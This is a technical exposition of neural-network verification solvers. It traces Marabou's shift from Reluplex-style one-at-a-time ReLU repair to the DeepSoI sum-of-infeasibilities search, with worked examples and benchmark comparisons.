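Marabou, the solver that produced the certificates in the previous section, began in 2019 as a from-scratch re-implementation of Reluplex, according to *Marabou 2.0*. At first it repaired one ReLU at a time. Its developers later changed the default to a method that measures the total violation across all ReLU pairs.

### The repair loop in Marabou

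In each round, the 2019 version takes the first of these steps that applies:

1. If it has repaired the same constraint more than a set number of times, it splits on that constraint.
2. If the bounds have become contradictory, it undoes an earlier split, or returns UNSAT if none is left to undo.
3. If the assignment violates a linear constraint, it makes a simplex step.
4. If a ReLU pair is broken, it repairs the pair.
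5. Otherwise, it returns SAT.

As in 2017, the solver therefore satisfies the linear constraints before it repairs a pair, but the main loop no longer contains any rules about ReLUs. Each type of constraint has its own code, which tests whether the constraint holds, proposes repairs, lists the cases for a split and derives bounds. For a ReLU pair with b = −5 and f = 3, this code proposes setting b to 3 or f to 0, the same repairs that Update_b and Update_f would make. If b is at most 5 and f is at most 7, the code lowers the upper bound of f to 5.

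This design made it easy to add other piecewise-linear functions, such as the maximum, for which Reluplex had no rule. The constraint y = max(x₁, x₂) splits into either y = x₁ with x₁ ≥ x₂, or y = x₂ with x₂ ≥ x₁.

Marabou also replaces GLPK with its own simplex engine. The developers had found that translating queries into GLPK and reading the results back slowed Reluplex down. They also wanted more control over the values given to variables, because ordinary simplex programs tend to leave variables at their bounds, while a ReLU pair may need a value in between. But they acknowledged in 2019 that they had made little use of this control. Marabou still handled the linear constraints and the ReLUs more or less separately, and they expected large gains from handling both at once.

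The documentation for Marabou's Python interface gives a default splitting threshold of 20, whereas the 2017 experiments used 5. This may explain why *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* attributes a threshold of 20 to the 2017 work. Without bound tightening, the cycle on the |x| query would continue for about 40 repairs before the first split with a threshold of 20, instead of nine with a threshold of 5.

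### What a repair ignores

A repair makes one pair hold, regardless of its effect on the others. In the |x| query, x is between −1 and 1 and y is between 1.5 and 2. Simplex first stops at f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0.5, with both weighted sums at 0. Both outputs should be 0, so the first pair is off by 1 and the second by 0.5, for a total error of 1.5. Setting f₁ to 0 corrects the first pair, but f₁ + f₂ has to equal y, which is 1.5, so f₂ rises to 1.5. The second pair is now off by 1.5, so the total error is unchanged, and it stays at 1.5 for the rest of the cycle.

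Setting x to 1 gives a better assignment. The weighted sums are then 1 and −1, so f₁ = 1 is correct and only f₂ = 0.5 is wrong. The other loop on this query, which started by raising b₁, reached this assignment. The assignment's total error of 0.5 is the lowest possible, but Reluplex doesn't calculate total error, so it keeps making repairs that cannot reduce it.

Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) describe the same weakness in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*. Their alternative solver considers only assignments that satisfy the relaxation and minimises the total error of the ReLU pairs.

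### The same idea for bounds

Linear programming has long used a total of this kind, the sum of infeasibilities, to find a first feasible point. King, Barrett and Dutertre brought it to SMT solvers in 2013 with *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT*. The simplex variant in most SMT solvers has a weakness similar to that of ReLU repair, because each round corrects one variable without regard to the others. The 2013 version adds up the amounts by which all variables violate their bounds, and never takes a step that increases the sum.

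In their example, x₁ = 2x₂ − x₃, and all three variables are 1. The bounds require x₁ to be between 3 and 7, x₂ to be at most 3 and x₃ to be at least 1. Only x₁ is out of bounds, by 2, so the total violation is 2. Raising x₂ by 1 or by 2 reduces the total to 0. Raising it by 3 would leave a total of 1, because x₂ would exceed its bound by 1. The solver chooses the smallest step that minimises the total, so it raises x₂ by 1.

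The solver cannot return to an earlier state while the total violation keeps falling, so it needs a safeguard such as Bland's rule only when the total stops falling. If the minimum total violation is above 0, the constraints have no solution.

King and his co-authors tested both versions in CVC4 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The new version solved 636 problems and the old one 629. The gain came entirely from 18 problems about biochemical reactions. The new version solved all of them, while the old one timed out on 8. In those 8 runs, the old version made an average of more than 18,000 pivots in a single check without finishing. On the standard benchmark library, where most checks need few pivots, the new version was slightly slower and solved one problem fewer.

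### An error for each ReLU pair

Wu and colleagues define the error of a ReLU pair as

min(f − b, f)

The first term is the error if the neuron is active, and the second is the error if it is inactive. The definition assumes the relaxation contains f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b, so neither term can be negative. The error is then 0 exactly when f = ReLU(b). If f − b = 0, then b = f ≥ 0, so the neuron is correctly active. If f = 0, then b ≤ 0, so it is correctly inactive. Without the inequality f ≥ b, which the 2017 calculus did not add to the tableau, f = 0 and b = 2 would give an error of −2, which could cancel a real violation elsewhere.

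The sum of these errors over all the ReLUs is 0 at a solution and positive at every other point of the relaxation. Simplex cannot minimise this sum directly because it is concave and can have several separate local minima. The sum of bound violations is convex, so a solver that keeps reducing it reaches the lowest value. In the |x| query with y = 1.5, the sum of ReLU errors is 1.5 − |x|, which is highest at x = 0 and falls towards both ends of the interval. The two ends are equally good here, but in another query one might be a solution and the other a local minimum where the sum is still positive.

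Wu and colleagues therefore fix one of the two terms for every neuron, which they call a phase pattern. The sum is then an ordinary linear function, and simplex can minimise it over the relaxation. For the |x| query, b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and f₁ + f₂ = y, so the four phase patterns are:

| Term for the first neuron | Term for the second neuron | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ − b₁ (active) | f₂ − b₂ (active) | y | 1.5 |
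| f₁ − b₁ (active) | f₂ (inactive) | y − x | 0.5 |
| f₁ (inactive) | f₂ − b₂ (active) | y + x | 0.5 |
| f₁ (inactive) | f₂ (inactive) | y | 1.5 |

A solution would make the sum for its own phases 0. None of the four minima is 0, so the query is UNSAT. (These minima apply to a relaxation with only f ≥ 0, f ≥ b and the initial bounds. Wu and colleagues also include the upper line of Planet's triangle, which already makes the relaxation of this query infeasible, so their solver would return UNSAT before minimising anything.)

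Choosing a phase pattern changes only the function that simplex minimises. All assignments in the relaxation remain available, whereas a split adds a phase equation that removes every assignment that doesn't satisfy it. The solver can therefore reverse a choice of phase without undoing any constraints.

### Searching through the phase patterns

A network with n undecided ReLUs has 2ⁿ phase patterns, so trying all of them would be no better than enumerating phases. Wu and colleagues search them at random instead, with a procedure called DeepSoI:

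1. Find a solution to the relaxation. If there is none, return UNSAT, and if the solution also satisfies every ReLU, return SAT.
2. Take the phase pattern that matches the signs of the b values in this solution, and minimise its sum.
3. Pick one ReLU at random, switch its term, and minimise the new sum.
4. Accept or reject the new pattern, and repeat step 3 from the current one.

If any minimum is 0, the solver returns SAT. If the current pattern has a minimum of c and the new one has a minimum of c′, the solver accepts the new pattern with probability

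min(1, e^(−β·(c′ − c)))

It therefore always accepts an improvement and occasionally accepts a worse pattern, which lets it leave a dead end. The experiments used β = 10, so a pattern that raises the minimum by 0.1 has a 37% chance of acceptance, while one that raises it by 1 has a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

To decide when to split, the solver counts rejected patterns instead of repairs. After T rejections, DeepSoI stops without an answer and the solver splits on a ReLU. Wu and colleagues set T to 2 for their main experiments. Accepted patterns don't count towards this limit, so the search can continue as long as it makes progress.

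In the satisfiable version of the query, x is between −1 and 1 and y is between 0.5 and 1. Simplex can stop at f₁ = 0.5 and y = 0.5 with everything else at 0. DeepSoI treats b = 0 as active, so the first pattern has both neurons active. Its sum is y, which has a minimum of 0.5. Switching the first neuron changes the sum to y + x, and switching the second changes it to y − x. Either sum has a minimum of 0. If the second neuron switches, simplex reaches 0 by setting x, f₁ and y to the same value, such as 0.5, and f₂ to 0, which solves the query. The earlier detours, in which simplex undid a repair, cannot occur because simplex now works towards satisfying the ReLUs too.

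On the unsatisfiable query, with the upper line left out, DeepSoI also starts with both neurons active. The first switch lowers the minimum from 1.5 to 0.5. Switching either neuron then raises it back to 1.5, so the solver almost certainly rejects the next two patterns and then splits. By then it has solved four minimisation problems, whereas Reluplex with a threshold of 5 makes nine repairs. A minimisation can take many more pivots than a repair, though each minimisation starts from the previous solution, with only the function to be minimised changed.

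Wu and colleagues prove that, without a limit on rejections, the probability that the search tries any given phase pattern approaches 1. The search would therefore eventually find a solution if one exists, which repair does not guarantee. But they give no bound on how long this takes, and with T = 2 the solver usually stops searching long before the guarantee would help. Trying every pattern would also prove UNSAT, but a large network has far too many, so DeepSoI still relies on splitting for most UNSAT proofs.

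### Choosing which ReLU to split on

Reluplex splits on the pair it has repaired most often. DeepSoI keeps an estimate for each ReLU of how strongly its phase affects the total error, called its pseudo-impact. The estimate starts at 0. Whenever the solver switches the neuron's term, it measures the change in the minimum, Δ = |c − c′|, and updates the estimate:

new estimate = γ·(old estimate) + (1 − γ)·Δ

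With γ = 0.5, as in the experiments, the latest change counts for half of the estimate. The solver splits on the ReLU with the highest estimate. Suppose in the unsatisfiable query it switches the second neuron, then tries the first, then tries the second again. The minimum changes by 1 each time, so the estimates are 0.5 for the first neuron and 0.75 for the second. The two neurons are equally important, so the difference reflects only how often the solver has tried each one. Such estimates are unreliable at first, so Wu and colleagues use a fixed order for the first few levels of splits.

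In larger networks, pseudo-impact has an advantage over the repair count, which can rise even for a neuron whose own phase hardly matters. Such a neuron's pseudo-impact stays low if switching its term leaves the total nearly unchanged. The ten extra neurons from the earlier example would all have a pseudo-impact of 0, because simplex can set either term to 0 without affecting anything else.

### Both procedures in the same solver

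Wu and colleagues implemented DeepSoI in Marabou, which still contained the Reluplex procedure, so they could run both on the same queries. They used 11 networks, each with 512 to 5,196 ReLUs, and 90 queries per network. The networks classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR10) and traffic signs (GTSR), or estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway (TaxiNet). Each query ran on a single thread for at most one hour of processor time. The figures below are totals over the networks for each application, and the times include only the queries that the procedure solved.

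| | Queries | Reluplex, solved | Reluplex, time (seconds) | DeepSoI, solved | DeepSoI, time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 270 | 79 | 13,328 | 136 | 14,427 |
| TaxiNet | 270 | 53 | 3,589 | 247 | 9,565 |
| CIFAR10 | 270 | 39 | 5,612 | 167 | 42,140 |
| GTSR | 180 | 92 | 63,100 | 180 | 22,731 |
| All | 990 | 263 | 85,629 | 730 | 88,863 |

DeepSoI solved almost three times as many queries as Reluplex in about the same total time. The total times are hard to compare because the two procedures solved different queries, but on the smaller traffic-sign network both solved all 90, Reluplex in 62,590 seconds and DeepSoI in 13,456. The gap in queries solved was widest on three of the larger networks, where Reluplex solved none of the 270 queries and DeepSoI solved 200.

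The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing repair. The DeepSoI runs used Gurobi to solve their linear problems. Wu and colleagues don't state which solver the Reluplex runs used, but repair has to change individual values in the tableau, so those runs probably used Marabou's own simplex engine, which is slower than Gurobi. The two configurations may also have chosen their splits differently.

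A separate test in the same paper gives a cleaner comparison. One configuration solved the relaxation in each branch and, if the solution violated any ReLU, split immediately without trying to repair it. This configuration solved 463 queries. Adding DeepSoI, with the same initial bounds and splitting rule, raised the total to 711. Switching the splitting rule to pseudo-impact raised it to 730, so most of the gain came from minimising the violation and only a little from choosing better splits.

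The configuration without any repair also solved more queries than Reluplex, 463 compared with 263. The 2017 work did not compare repair with immediate splitting, and this result is the closest thing to that comparison. It suggests that repair may have hurt performance overall on networks of this size, but the doubt about the linear solver applies here too, so the result doesn't settle the question.

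DeepSoI solved fewer queries than ERAN, another leading solver at the time, when the time limit was short, but more once the limit exceeded 30 seconds. Wu and colleagues think this is because DeepSoI spends longer on each branch, which isn't worthwhile on easy queries. Two copies of DeepSoI running in parallel, with different rules for choosing splits, solved many more satisfiable queries than ERAN with two threads, and about as many unsatisfiable ones.

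On satisfiable queries, a search that needs less computation might find counterexamples just as well, as random sampling did on the ACAS Xu networks. Wu and colleagues tested this with AutoAttack, a strong attack program that looks for small changes to an image that alter its label but cannot prove that none exist. For 120 combinations of a digit image and a network, they took the smallest change that AutoAttack found and used their solver to look for a smaller one. The solver found one that AutoAttack had missed in 53.3% of cases, and reduced the change by 26.3% on average.

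### How many rejections to allow

Wu and colleagues also varied the rejection limit T. They used 360 queries on one digit network and one taxiway network, with Marabou's own simplex engine and a fixed order of splits. The averages cover only unsatisfiable queries that every setting solved.

| Rejections allowed (T) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable queries solved | 192 | 199 | 196 | 204 | 203 | 207 |
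| Unsatisfiable queries solved | 91 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 90 | 89 |
| Average time, unsatisfiable (seconds) | 97.75 | 129.0 | 83.6 | 108.1 | 137.0 | 187.8 |
| Average number of search states, unsatisfiable | 12,948 | 12,712 | 6,122 | 5,586 | 6,404 | 8,948 |

A higher limit tends to help on satisfiable queries because the solver spends longer looking for a solution before it splits. It can also help on unsatisfiable queries, which is more surprising because there is no solution to find. Raising T from 2 to 3 halved the number of search states and cut the average time by a third. Wu and colleagues believe the solver reuses bounds that simplex derives while minimising the error. The pivots after a failed repair in Reluplex could also produce useful bounds. Beyond T = 4, the additional minimisations take more time than they save.

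### What Marabou runs today

By 2024, DeepSoI had replaced the Reluplex procedure as Marabou's default at each state of the search. *Marabou 2.0* reports that DeepSoI consistently outperforms the Reluplex procedure in practice. The README in Guy Katz's copy of Marabou also gives DeepSoI as the default, together with DeepPoly, which carries linear bounds through the network layer by layer.

It is less clear whether users can still choose the old loop. The program included it in 2022, when Wu and colleagues ran it for their comparison, and the description of DeepSoI as the default suggests there is an alternative. But the README mentions no setting that restores one-at-a-time repair. The Python documentation that lists the splitting threshold of 20 has no options for DeepSoI, so it probably describes an older version.

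Other changes in Marabou suit the new procedure. Like PICID, the solver includes a variable c = f − b for each ReLU from the start, so that splits change only bounds and add no equations. The developers found that this reduced the running time of the simplex engine by more than 50%. The bound c ≥ 0 also gives the inequality f ≥ b that the error function requires, and c is the error term for an active neuron. Because DeepSoI is random, Marabou can run several copies on the same query with different random seeds and take the first answer.

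Marabou's README recommends using Gurobi to solve the linear problems faster. With Gurobi, Marabou no longer depends on the simplex engine that its developers wrote in 2019 to gain more control over repairs. It keeps only Reluplex's broader strategy of solving a relaxation first, trying to satisfy the ReLUs without choosing their phases, and splitting when this fails.

### Other work that uses the original loop

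Other researchers have also used repair in its 2017 form. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2021) applies Reluplex unchanged to the fully connected layers at the end of an image classifier. The earlier convolutional and pooling layers turn the image into a list of features, and Reluplex searches for a small change to these features that alters the label. Two further algorithms then try to reconstruct an image from the changed features, the second using ordinary linear programming. If no image fits, the method discards the counterexample. For one handwritten 6, Reluplex found no label change when each feature could move by up to 0.2, but at 0.3 the network could classify it as a 5. An UNSAT answer covers only a range of feature values, so it doesn't directly show how much the image itself can change before the label does. The step that reverses max-pooling is also inexact, because it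 can lower values but never raise them. If the four values in a window are 1, 1, 5 and 6 and the changed feature is 8, the maximum stays at 6. The original network still misclassified all the generated images in the test set.

Marabou is still in use, and *Marabou Tutorial* explains how to install and run it. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou came second overall and first among CPU-based solvers. But the leading tools now rely mainly on propagating bounds through the network, often on GPUs, instead of on simplex. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) lists Reluplex and Marabou among earlier exact verifiers but builds on bound propagation, because such tools have won every recent competition.
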